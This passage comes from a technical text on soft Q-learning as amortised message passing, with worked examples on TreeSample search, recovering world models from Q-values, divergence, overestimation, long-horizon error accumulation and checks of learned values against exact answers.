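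For language models, *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the soft Q-value of a partial response as the temperature times the log-probability that the finished response succeeds. This is a backward message with the original language model as the action prior. The method uses path consistency to train on responses from any source. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) applies the soft equations to steps of reasoning and treats the language model as a soft Q-function, since $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ differs from $Q(s,a)$ only by the value of the state.

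The entropy term can be a problem when some actions are dangerous. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), which aims to learn without unsafe exploration, points out that this term amounts to a KL penalty for departing from a uniform policy. A soft policy therefore gives every action some probability, including the dangerous ones.

*Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses the recursion to measure people's ability from the actions they took in a task. It fits one Q-function shared by everyone and an ability score for each person. The soft Bellman equation enters the fit only as a penalty with an adjustable weight. When the weight is zero, the recorded actions alone determine the Q-function, and larger weights make it agree more closely with the task's known rules and rewards.

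## What a trained Q-function stores and how far it carries over

Belief propagation recomputes all its messages for each new set of factors. A trained soft Q-network returns an approximate message in one evaluation, because training has already done the summing over possible futures. If training takes $T$ units of compute, an exact solution takes $C$ and one evaluation takes $c$, the network uses less compute in total than solving each query exactly after about $T/(C-c)$ queries. Its inference is called "amortised" because the compute used in training is spread over many queries.

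A learner can reuse its work in three ways:

- *Across visits to a state.* A table of Q-values is enough for this. Once an entry is accurate, the agent can read it on every later visit.
- *Across similar states.* In the three-variable chain, the prefixes 00 and 10 have the same value, but a table with one entry per prefix learns it twice. A network shares its parameters between the two, so an update for one also changes the other. Exact merging needs prefixes with equal values, whereas a network can also exploit values that are only close.
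- *Across problems.* The network needs a description of the problem, such as its goal or its factor graph, as part of the input. Without one, it stores the answer for a single reward function in a single environment.

Sharing can also do harm, since an update that improves one state's value may worsen another's.

### Iterative and amortised inference

Millidge and colleagues divide reinforcement learning algorithms into iterative and amortised methods. Iterative methods, such as belief propagation, optimise the distribution over actions for the current state. Amortised methods adjust the parameters of one function to do well on average over a dataset. Both maximise expected reward plus entropy, but only amortised methods can accept a loss in one state for a gain in another, because they optimise an average.

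They also distinguish a policy, which gives a distribution over the next action, from a plan, which is a whole sequence of actions.

| | Iterative | Amortised |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Iterative linear-quadratic control | Policy gradients, Q-learning, soft actor-critic |
| Plan | Cross-entropy method, path-integral control, sequential Monte Carlo | None in 2020 |

The planners in the lower left cell run at decision time. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences, keeps those whose reward passes a threshold, and samples again near them. Path-integral control instead weights every sequence by its exponentiated reward. Iterative linear-quadratic control uses a linear approximation of the dynamics and a quadratic approximation of the costs. All three repeat the whole calculation in the next state.

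An exact backward sweep belongs in the iterative column, opposite Q-learning.

### Searching part of the tree

TreeSample, which Buesing and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early direct test of how much of an iterative computation a network can store. It addresses problems in which looking up a factor is expensive and the budget covers only a small part of the tree of prefixes. The algorithm stores the prefixes it has visited, with Q-values and visit counts for their next choices, and repeats three steps:

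1. Walk down from the root. At each stored prefix $x$, choose the value $a$ that maximises
$$Q(a\mid x)+c\,\max\bigl(Q^\phi(a\mid x),\epsilon\bigr)\frac{\sqrt{\eta(x)}}{1+\eta(x,a)}.$$
Here $\eta$ counts visits, $Q^\phi$ is a default Q-value, and $c$ and $\epsilon$ are positive constants. The second term favours choices with few visits.
2. On reaching a prefix that is not yet stored, look up its reward, store it and give its next choices their default Q-values.
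3. Return to the root, recomputing each Q-value on the way with the soft Bellman equation.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search takes averages or maxima in the last step because it is used to find the best move. TreeSample needs total weights, so it uses log-sum-exp. Samples are then drawn step by step from the softmax of the stored Q-values, or of the defaults beyond the end of the stored tree.

Without a network, the default is the value a choice would have if all factors were 1. In the three-variable chain, both values of $x_1$ start with weight 4, the number of ways to set the other two variables. If the search then looks up the rewards for the prefixes 0, 00 and 000, the weight of $x_1=0$ rises to 8 after 00 and to 14 after 000, while the weight of $x_1=1$ stays at 4. The policy now chooses $x_1=0$ with probability 0.78, although the correct probability is 0.6. Further search corrects this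 by raising the weight of $x_1=0$ to 15 and the weight of $x_1=1$ to 10.

Once the search has visited everything below a prefix, the values there are exact and the algorithm doesn't search there again. A budget large enough to search the whole tree gives the exact distribution.

### Search against sampling and belief propagation

Buesing and colleagues ran TreeSample on 1,000 random versions of the ten-variable, five-value chain described earlier. They allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per chain, enough for less than 0.1% of the prefixes. They mainly compared it with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial assignments in parallel and copies the promising ones, but can't go back to one it has dropped. They ran the same comparison on chains with shuffled variables and on two families of graphs with loops. The table gives the average KL divergence from the target (lower is better).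 The values in the last two columns omit $\log Z$, which is too hard to compute there, so they can be negative.

| Method | Chains | Shuffled chains | Random factors | NOT and MAJORITY factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSample | 0.53 | 3.41 | −28.89 | −38.70 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 1.94 | 7.08 | −24.09 | −35.90 |
| Belief propagation | exact | exact | −21.50 | −31.48 |
| Gibbs sampling | – | – | −18.67 | −25.12 |

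On the ordinary chains, sequential Monte Carlo needed more than 30 times TreeSample's budget to match it. The merged recursion solves a chain exactly with far fewer evaluations than either method, but the comparison shows how well each does without exploiting the chain structure.

The scoring also favours TreeSample. The other methods return a finite list of samples, and the entropy of a list can't exceed the logarithm of its length. With 10,000 evaluations and ten steps, sequential Monte Carlo can maintain about 1,000 assignments, for an entropy of at most 6.9. TreeSample returns a policy, which can spread its probability over all 9.8 million assignments, for an entropy of up to 16.1. Part of its advantage on graphs with loops may therefore come from returning a policy instead of samples, and belief propagation's poor score there doesn't mean that its conditional probabilities were equally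 poor.

Sequential Monte Carlo did better than TreeSample on problems with few variables that each take very many values. Buesing and colleagues also expect it to catch up when factors take little compute to evaluate, because TreeSample has to traverse its tree before every evaluation.

### How much the network stored

The next experiments replaced the default Q-values with a learned network. For each problem, which had 20 yes/no variables, one process searched with a budget of 2,500 evaluations, drew 128 assignments from the result and saved the Q-values along them. Another process trained the network to match these values by least squares. A saved value could already contain many backups, unlike a one-step target in soft Q-learning. The search used the latest network for its defaults, so the search and the network improved each other.

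The table shows the change in KL divergence relative to TreeSample without a network, as the median of 20 runs. All tests used graphs of 20 variables.

| Network | Training problems | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The test graph itself | −3.61 | −3.63 |
| Graph network | The test graph itself | −3.86 | −3.87 |
| Graph network | A new graph each time, 20 variables | −2.05 | −2.23 |
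| Graph network | 12 variables | −2.12 | −2.22 |
| Graph network | 16 variables | −2.52 | −2.64 |
| Graph network | 24 variables | −1.83 | −2.35 |

When the network had trained on the same graph, adding search improved the result by only 0.02, so the network had stored almost everything the search could find. However, the runs varied a lot, and the middle half of the results for the network without search ranged from −5.73 to −0.60.

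When the network was trained on one graph, its performance levelled off after about 1,500 searches, or 3.75 million reward evaluations. The whole tree for 20 yes/no variables has only about 2.1 million prefixes, so an exhaustive sweep would have given the exact answer with fewer evaluations. Training is therefore worthwhile only if the network also works on other graphs.

The graph network did carry over. It has one small network for each type of variable, factor and link, and connects copies of them to match whatever graph it receives. Information then passes along the links for four rounds, much as in belief propagation. Networks trained on 12 or 16 variables did at least as well on 20 variables as one trained on 20. Adding search helped more here than on the familiar graph, by 0.10 to 0.52.

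Adding sequential Monte Carlo to a trained network worsened the score on new graphs from −0.97 to +2.56, because a short list of samples replaced a high-entropy policy.

### Learning the message rule itself

A Q-network goes straight from a state to its message. *RAMP* (2026) instead learns the local rule that turns incoming messages into an outgoing one. It fits models in which hidden variables form a tree and the data are at the leaves. For a continuous hidden variable $j$, the sum in the belief propagation rule becomes an integral, which can be computed exactly only for simple distributions. RAMP replaces the integral with a neural network $g$ on each link:

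$$\eta_{j\to k}=g_{j\to k}\Bigl(\sum_{i\neq k}\eta_{i\to j}\Bigr).$$

The numbers $\eta$ describe a distribution, and adding the $\eta$ of two distributions gives the $\eta$ of their product. For a normal distribution, they are simple functions of the mean and variance.

This form of amortisation keeps the tree, so each network needs to learn only one link, and a single pass in and out gives a distribution for every hidden variable. On trees with normal distributions and linear links, where exact inference is possible, RAMP's estimates correlated with the true hidden values almost as closely as the exact estimates did. When the tree was wrong, accuracy fell for hidden variables that the error had separated from the right data, but barely changed for those that still split the data correctly, even if the branches beyond them were wrong.

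For a time series, RAMP can use the same three networks at every step, one each for messages from the past, the future and the current observation. Trained on images of a swinging pendulum, RAMP recovered the angular velocity, which no single image contains, with an $R^2$ of 0.64 on test data. A competing model with linear links between hidden states recovered the angle slightly better but failed on the velocity ($R^2=-0.19$). RAMP's guarantees require the graph to be a tree, and extending it to graphs with loops is still future work.

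### Recovering the transition probabilities

A Q-function also contains information about the environment, though a single goal may not reveal much of it. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the value of a state depends on its distance from the exit, so two states at the same distance look identical. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked when Q-values for several goals determine the transition probabilities. For each goal $g$, the Bellman equation with expected values is

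$$Q(s,a,g)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)\bigr].$$

If the Q-values, rewards and policies are known, the only unknowns are the probabilities, and the equations are linear in them.

The gamble from the discussion of random transitions has a Q-value of −9 and leads to states worth 0 and −10. If these are the only possible next states, the state worth 0 must have a probability of 0.1. If there might also be a third next state, worth −5, a Q-value of −9 fits a 0.2 chance of that state and a 0.8 chance of the state worth −10 equally well. The gamble's Q-value for a second goal can show which probabilities are right. If the third state is worth −10 for that goal and the other two are worth 0, the Q-value is 0 when the third state is impossible and −2 when it has a probability of 0.2.

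The calculation must use the same recursion as the training. A learner that averaged exponentials would have given the gamble a value of −2.30, and solving the expected-value equation with that number gives an incorrect 0.77 chance of a lucky outcome.

Letcher and colleagues prove that with deterministic transitions and finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, though the exit in the maze is an exception. Arbitrary random transitions require at least as many goals as states. If an action can lead to at most $N$ known states, $N-1$ goals are enough, as in the gamble. Learning the values of one goal under many policies or discount factors is not a substitute in general.

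The P-learning algorithm reverses Q-learning by holding the Q-values fixed and adjusting a model of the transitions until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. Since the Q-values don't change, this is an ordinary minimisation with a fixed objective. If there are too few goals, many models satisfy the equation, and the tabular version returns the one closest to its initial guess.

The poster *Extracting World Models From Q-values* applies the same approach to a grid of four rooms with 68 states. With 40 goals, the recovered model was perfect, and the agent could plan a route around a newly forbidden state. The model recovered from 35 goals gave a suboptimal route, and the one from 30 goals led to dangerous behaviour.

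For continuous states, the theory requires more goals than the experiments needed. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to one of four positions. The Q-values had a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the recovered model's error was only 0.00012, possibly because P-learning compares Q-values with each other, so adding the same error $c$ to all of them changes the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation by only $(1-\gamma)c$. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal on new goals, including reaching a given velocity, which was never rewarded in training. Across networks of different sizes, those that performed better on the training goals gave more accurate models (rank correlation −0.98 between performance and model error).

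A Q-function trained on enough goals can therefore be used for new rewards, but only through extraction and a second round of planning. The original network still gives values only for the goals it was trained on. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

### The gap between the network and the exact answer

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the error of a trained inference network into two parts. The approximation gap is the error of the best distribution in the allowed family, and the amortisation gap is the extra error from the network not outputting that distribution.

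With a few discrete actions, a softmax can represent any policy, so there is no approximation gap. In the four-end-point example, the soft policy goes up with probability 0.75 after left and 0.5 after right. If a network cannot distinguish the two states, it has to use one probability for both. The best single probability is about 0.62, which lowers expected reward plus entropy from 0.588 to 0.553. All of this loss is amortisation gap, because optimising separately in each state would recover it. A bell-shaped policy over continuous actions would also have an approximation gap if two separate regions of actions were good.

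Measurements of the split come mainly from variational autoencoders, in which an encoder network infers hidden variables from each data point. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found the two gaps about equal on images of handwritten digits. The amortisation gap was larger than the other on images of clothing and much larger on colour photographs. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap.

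For control, *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) found that a policy network's suboptimal estimates did little harm to its test scores but kept it from exploring the best actions during training. The paper's alternative feeds the gradient of the objective back into the network for several rounds, which brings the estimates closer to optimal. Unlike an ordinary policy network, it can also adapt without retraining when the Q-function changes.

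Another remedy is to compute more at decision time. Millidge and colleagues propose using the trained policy as the action prior for another round of inference. If that policy already reflects the same rewards, this counts them twice. In the example, the prior after going left would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the weights would be 0.6 and 0.2. The agent would then go up with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75.

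*Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the policy as the starting point for a planner. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal through a small hole in a wall. Planning determined the actions early in training, when the policy was uncertain, and barely changed them by the end. This matches the result for TreeSample on a familiar graph.

More recent methods use search in the same way. The planner in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) uses a network to propose promising actions, then simulates them within a fixed budget. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improved trained agents' performance on distant goals with less than a second of planning and no retraining. Search also worked substantially better with a Q-function than with a state-value function in *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026).

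### When search makes things worse

Search improves on the network only if the network's values are comparable across states. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained Q-functions with the hard Bellman equation on puzzles and planning problems. Their graph network takes the state, the goal and the available actions as one set of facts, so it accepts problems of any size. In a block-stacking domain, the network trained on problems with at most 29 blocks and solved every test problem, with up to 488 blocks, by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. The table gives the share of 90 test problems solved in five domains, with and without a search of up to 10,000 steps.

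| Domain | Highest Q-value only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% |

Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. Large problems offer so many actions that the search runs out of budget. The network is also better at ranking the actions within one state than at scoring different states against each other, and search relies on comparing states.

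The four-end-point example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's Q-values are correct at the root but 0.5 too high for both moves after left. Because the error is the same for both moves, it leaves the policy unchanged. A one-step search, however, recomputes the value of going left from these inflated Q-values and gets 0.277 instead of −0.223, which lowers the probability of going right from 0.556 to 0.431.

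Search clearly helped on puzzles of the same size as in training. In Sokoban on a $10\times10$ grid, the Q-function alone solved 681 of 1,000 test puzzles, and with search it solved all of them after examining 207 positions on average.

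## How learned messages go wrong and the checks that show it

An exact backward sweep computes each message once, after the messages it depends on are final. A bootstrapped learner updates all its messages together through shared parameters, using noisy targets and incomplete data. Any of these differences can cause inflated Q-values like those that misled the one-step search above, and each cause needs a different remedy.

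### Divergence

Bootstrapped learning can diverge with only two states and one weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both values should be 0. The learner represents the values as $w$ and $2w$, which is exactly right at $w=0$.

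An update at the first state moves its value $w$ toward the target $\gamma\cdot 2w$, so the weight changes by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(2\gamma w-w)=\eta\,(2\gamma-1)\,w.$$

If $\gamma$ is above 1/2, every such update moves $w$ further from 0, because raising the first value also raises its target. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and 100 updates increase a weight of 1 to about 2,200. Each state has only one action, so log-sum-exp returns that action's value, and soft Q-learning makes the same updates.

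Each update at the second state changes $w$ by $-0.4\eta w$, which moves it back toward zero. The learner therefore converges if it updates the second state more than twice as often as the first. An agent that learns from its own steps does this because it stays in the second state. If a learner samples the two states equally often, its weight grows without limit.

This kind of divergence requires bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, a combination Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad. Data is off-policy when its mix of states differs from what the current policy would visit. According to Rawat, any two of the three are safe together. The backgammon program TD-Gammon bootstrapped with a neural network but learned from its own games, and it succeeded. Leemon Baird's star-shaped example of 1995 has all three. Five outer states lead to one inner state, the learner samples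 all six equally often, and the weights grow without bound even though the value function is linear.

Learned messages can diverge even in a tree-structured MDP. Suppose the second state ends the episode with reward 0, and there is no discount. An exact sweep sets the second state's value to 0, then the first state's. With the shared weight, an update at the first state changes $w$ by $+\eta w$ and one at the second changes it by $-4\eta w$. If the data contain the first step more than four times as often as the last, as they might when many recorded episodes stop early, $w$ diverges. The exact method avoids this because it stores each message separately, so updating a parent's value cannot change a child's.

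Target networks only slow the divergence. In the first version of the example, each refresh multiplies the weight by up to $2\gamma=1.8$, so ten refreshes multiply it by up to 357. A more flexible function can help. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number $u$ and represented the values as $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, the values first grew and then converged to 0.

They also tested how often this happens in practice, with 336 variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. No run grew without bound, but in many the estimates passed 100, and some exceeded a million before they came back down. Estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs when the network supplied its own targets, and least often with a target network. Longer multi-step targets made this rarer, and sampling surprising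 transitions more heavily made it more common. Larger networks also made it more common, contrary to the prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that practical safeguards have made the instability manageable without removing it.

### Overestimation

Noise in the Q-values raises their log-sum-exp on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At $\alpha=1$ the four cases are:

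| Estimates | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 1.693 | 1.127 | 1.127 | −0.307 |

The average is 0.910, but the correct value is $\log 2=0.693$, so the backup is too high by 0.217 even though each estimate is right on average. The excess comes from the mixed cases, where log-sum-exp gives most of the weight to the overestimated action. If both actions always had the same error, only the first and last cases would occur, and their average is exactly $\log 2$.

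The bias grows as the temperature falls, because a smaller $\alpha$ moves more weight to the larger estimate:

| Temperature $\alpha$ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | toward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess | 0.025 | 0.217 | 0.465 | 0.5 |

The last column is ordinary Q-learning with a hard maximum. Soft backups thus overestimate their own target less than hard ones do. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) instead concludes that log-sum-exp may worsen overestimation, because it compares the estimate with the largest true value. The soft estimate in the example is 0.910 above that value. Most of the excess is the $\log 2$ that comes from having two options, which a uniform action prior removes.

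Overestimation changes the policy when some branches are noisier than others. In the four-end-point example, such errors on the two moves after left raise the average value of going left from −0.223 to −0.045. A policy based on that value goes right with probability 0.511 instead of 0.556. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, point out that noise does most harm when the gap between two actions is about as large as the noise. Noise rarely reverses a much larger gap, and choosing the worse action loses little value when the gap is much smaller.

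Their remedy, G-learning, starts with a high temperature and lowers it as data accumulate. Suppose the two actions are really worth 0 and −1, with the same noise as before, and the backup uses a uniform action prior. The best true value is 0. At a very high temperature the backup averages over the two actions and gives −0.5, which is too low. At a very low temperature it takes the larger estimate, which is 0.25 on average and so too high. Near $\alpha=0.39$ the two errors cancel. Fox and colleagues show that such a temperature always exists when the estimates are unbiased, but finding it requires knowing the true values. They instead lower the temperature on a fixed schedule, which they tune with short trial runs.

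This remedy suits an agent that wants the best ordinary policy and can treat the temperature as a training device. It does not suit someone who wants to sample from a given distribution, because changing $\alpha$ changes the distribution. Combining several networks leaves $\alpha$ alone. With two independent networks in the first example, the results are:

| Estimate for each action | Average log-sum-exp | Error |
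|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.910 | +0.217 |
| Average of two networks | 0.807 | +0.114 |
| Smaller of two networks | 0.356 | −0.337 |

Averaging is not enough because an average of positive biases is still positive, as *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (2023) explains. Taking the minimum can overcorrect and make the bias negative, as it does here. Double Q-learning, which chooses the best action with one network and evaluates it with another, also has a negative bias, according to *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021). The right correction depends on the amount of noise, which changes during training.

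### Errors that add up over long horizons

A single excess of 0.217 may be harmless, but each backup passes its error to the parent state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to their log-sum-exp. Without a discount, an error shared by all the actions in a state therefore reaches the parent in full, and the parent's backup adds its own. If every state had the two noisy actions of the example, the excess after ten backups would be 2.17. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an episode that never ends, it would approach 21.5.

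Seohong Park's 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that this accumulation is the main reason Q-learning has not scaled the way next-token prediction has. A language model's training targets are words that someone wrote, so they contain no earlier prediction error. Park estimates that current Q-learning fails on problems of more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, from Go programs to reasoning models, did not rely on one-step bootstrapping.

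*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on a combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so exploration did not affect the results. The experiment compared ordinary one-step targets with targets that add up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Performance with one-step targets fell faster as the lock grew. The two learners had similar errors against their own targets, but the one-step learner's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, smaller learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not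 at all.

The lock is difficult because it requires the most precision at the start, where the errors are largest. A wrong action in the first state wastes one step, so the two Q-values there differ by only 1, while both are close to −4,096 in the longest lock. Near the end, a wrong action wastes thousands of steps. Errors matter only if they differ between the two actions, but at the start a difference of just 1 between the errors can reverse the choice.

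Park and colleagues then trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The table gives success rates with the largest datasets after one million training updates, a fifth of the full run. The last column shows results for SHARSA, which chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and learns values only from one subgoal to the next.

| Task | One-step targets | Multi-step targets | SHARSA |
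|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot in a maze | 5% | 82% | 48% |
| Button puzzle, 4×5 | 19% | 20% | 93% |
| Button puzzle, 4×6 | 11% | 7% | 56% |
| Moving eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the tasks. Longer targets alone greatly improved the maze result, but the other three tasks improved only when the method also gave the policy nearby subgoals, which shortened its task. The robot results therefore support the idea that long horizons are the obstacle, but the lock is better evidence that bootstrapping errors are the cause.

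Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step targets assume the recorded steps are close to optimal within each segment. Path consistency learning avoids this assumption when transitions are deterministic.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a more general limit. Training on fixed-length segments can make a good and a bad policy indistinguishable, even with deterministic transitions and unlimited data. If an early choice affects only a reward fifty steps later, and the learner trains on ten-step segments with nothing to connect them, no amount of data will show which choice was better. The paper presents this as a complement to the scaling results. Shorter horizons reduce accumulated error, but they are safe only if the segments still contain the information that distinguishes the policies.

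### Small Bellman errors, large value errors

The Bellman error is the difference between a Q-value and its target, and a learner can measure it at every step. The value error is the distance from the true Q-value, which is usually unknown. The lock experiment already showed that the two can come apart. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why. For a fixed policy, if $\Delta$ is the value error and $\epsilon$ the Bellman error, then

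$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(s',a')\bigr].$$

The Bellman error is a difference of value errors, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. With $\gamma=0.99$, a function that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. A function whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although its value errors are 100 times smaller. At this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

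Without a discount, the errors in a Q-value and its successor can cancel completely in the Bellman error. In a chain of 100 steps where the last Q-value is too high by 1 and every earlier one is exactly consistent with its successor, the Bellman error is 1 at the last step and 0 at the other 99. The average Bellman error is only 0.01, but every Q-value is too high by 1.

When transitions are missing from the dataset, the Bellman error can be 0 even though the learned values are wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues describe two states with no rewards, where the dataset contains the step from the first state to the second but nothing after it. The true values are 0, but if the learner assigns $C$ to the first state and $C/\gamma$ to the second, the Bellman error on the dataset is 0 for any $C$. An exact sweep can't make this mistake because it starts at the leaves, where the rewards fix the values.

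They tested both problems on simulated robots with deterministic physics, estimating the values of a fixed expert policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly with the full gradient. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, regressed toward targets computed from a frozen copy of its value estimate, as soft Q-learning does with a target network. The table shows results on data from the noisiest version of the expert. The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value.

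| Robot | Full gradient: Bellman error | Full gradient: value error | Frozen copy: Bellman error | Frozen copy: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The method trained with the full gradient had a far smaller Bellman error than the one trained against a frozen copy of the network, but its value error was larger every time. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to the full gradient, which can change the values of unseen next actions until the Bellman equation balances. Training against a frozen copy can't do that, so its accuracy depends on how well the network generalises to those actions during training. The loss measured against the frozen copy is no better a guide to accuracy. But the Bellman error is still useful within one method on data from the policy under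 evaluation, where it correlated strongly with the value error.

### Messages that ignore what the agent does not know

Exact messages can also mislead an agent if they come from a guessed model of the environment. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make this criticism of the framework in Levine's tutorial in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. They argue that an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to consider what its actions will teach it. The usual soft backup instead treats the current averages of unknown rewards and transition probabilities as if they were certain.

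Their example has $N$ actions and episodes of one step. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to $N$ give slightly less, 0.999. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The best plan is to try action 2 once and then keep whichever of the first two actions is better. At worst, this loses 3 in reward in a single episode. A soft policy uses the average reward for action 2, which is 0, so it rarely tries it. With ten actions and $\alpha=0.1$, it would try action 2 about once in 196,000 episodes.

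O'Donoghue and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true environment from the start. The best plan has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws an environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it, has an average regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to $N$ at the best temperature, and typically exponentially at a fixed temperature.

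Their alternative, K-learning, averages the exponentiated value over the agent's uncertainty before normalising. Action 2 then has weight $\tfrac12(e^{2/\alpha}+e^{-2/\alpha})$ instead of $e^0=1$. The table gives the probability of trying it, with ten actions:

| Temperature $\alpha$ | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.999 |

This is the same average of exponentials that overrated the gamble under random transitions. The optimism hurt the agent in that case because the odds stayed the same however often it gambled. Here, a single try removes the uncertainty, and the agent stops if the result is bad.

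For problems with many steps, K-learning adds a bonus to the soft backup:

$$K(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha\,n(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ are the agent's current averages, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried $a$ in $s$, and $\sigma$ reflects its initial uncertainty. The temperature changes on a schedule. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the resulting policy gives positive probability to every action that might be optimal. Its regret guarantee matches Thompson sampling's up to logarithmic factors.

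"Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference" compares soft Q-learning, K-learning and Thompson sampling on DeepSea, an $N\times N$ grid in which the agent falls one row per step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by going right every time. An agent that moves at random succeeds on average once in $2^N$ episodes, or about once in a million for $N=20$. With both tables and neural networks, K-learning and Thompson sampling learned to solve large grids, while soft Q-learning failed.

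O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that soft methods work very well where exploration is not the difficulty, and they leave open how well K-learning scales to large problems that need generalisation. Nuijten and colleagues later addressed the weakness in exploration differently, with an information-seeking planner. An agent given all the factors, as in the three-variable chain, has no uncertainty about the rewards, but if it trains only on its own samples it may still never visit the leaf that holds most of the weight.

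### Checking the root against an exact answer

The most informative test is to run the full training code on a tree small enough to solve exactly, and compare the learned $V$ at the root with $\log Z$. Every quantity in the three-variable chain is known, and its exact root value is 3.219. Several common mistakes give recognisable numbers instead:

| Root value | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 5.011 | The agent can set the variables in any order, and nobody corrected the reward for the six paths to each outcome |
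| 2.197 | The targets take a plain maximum |
| 1.428 | The targets average the next Q-values under the policy and leave out its entropy |
| 1.139 | The backup averages over actions instead of summing |

A value slightly above 3.219 suggests overestimation from noise. The check should also cover the states below the root, since an overestimate in one branch can cancel an underestimate in another.

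A constant error in a state's Q-values does not affect the policy, so the policy needs a separate test. The test is to sample complete episodes and sum $r-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over each, which gives the realised soft return. If the policy is exactly right and transitions are deterministic, every episode gives the same total. In the chain, the assignment 000 gives $\log 9-\log 0.36=3.219$, and 011 gives $\log 2-\log 0.08=3.219$. A uniformly random policy gives 4.277 and 2.773 for the same assignments, and its average over all episodes is 2.975, which is below $\log Z$ by the policy's KL divergence from the target. The expected total cannot exceed $\log Z$, so a sample average clearly above it indicates a bug.

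### Comparing predicted and realised returns

Larger problems have no exact answer, but one can still compare the predicted $V(s_t)$ with the soft return that the agent goes on to collect. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which $Q(s_t,a_t)$ exceeds its target $r_t+V(s_{t+1})$. If the policy is the softmax of the Q-values, the substitution that gave the path consistency equation now leaves these errors over:

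$$V(s_t)-\sum_{i\ge t}\bigl[r_i-\alpha\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\bigr]=\sum_{i\ge t}\delta_i.$$

The error in the prediction is the sum of the signed Bellman errors along the rest of the episode. If these average +0.01, the prediction 500 steps from the end is 5 too high, although the squared error at each step may look negligible. With random transitions, the same formula holds for each episode, and we average over many episodes to remove the effect of luck. A discount multiplies each term by the corresponding power of $\gamma$.

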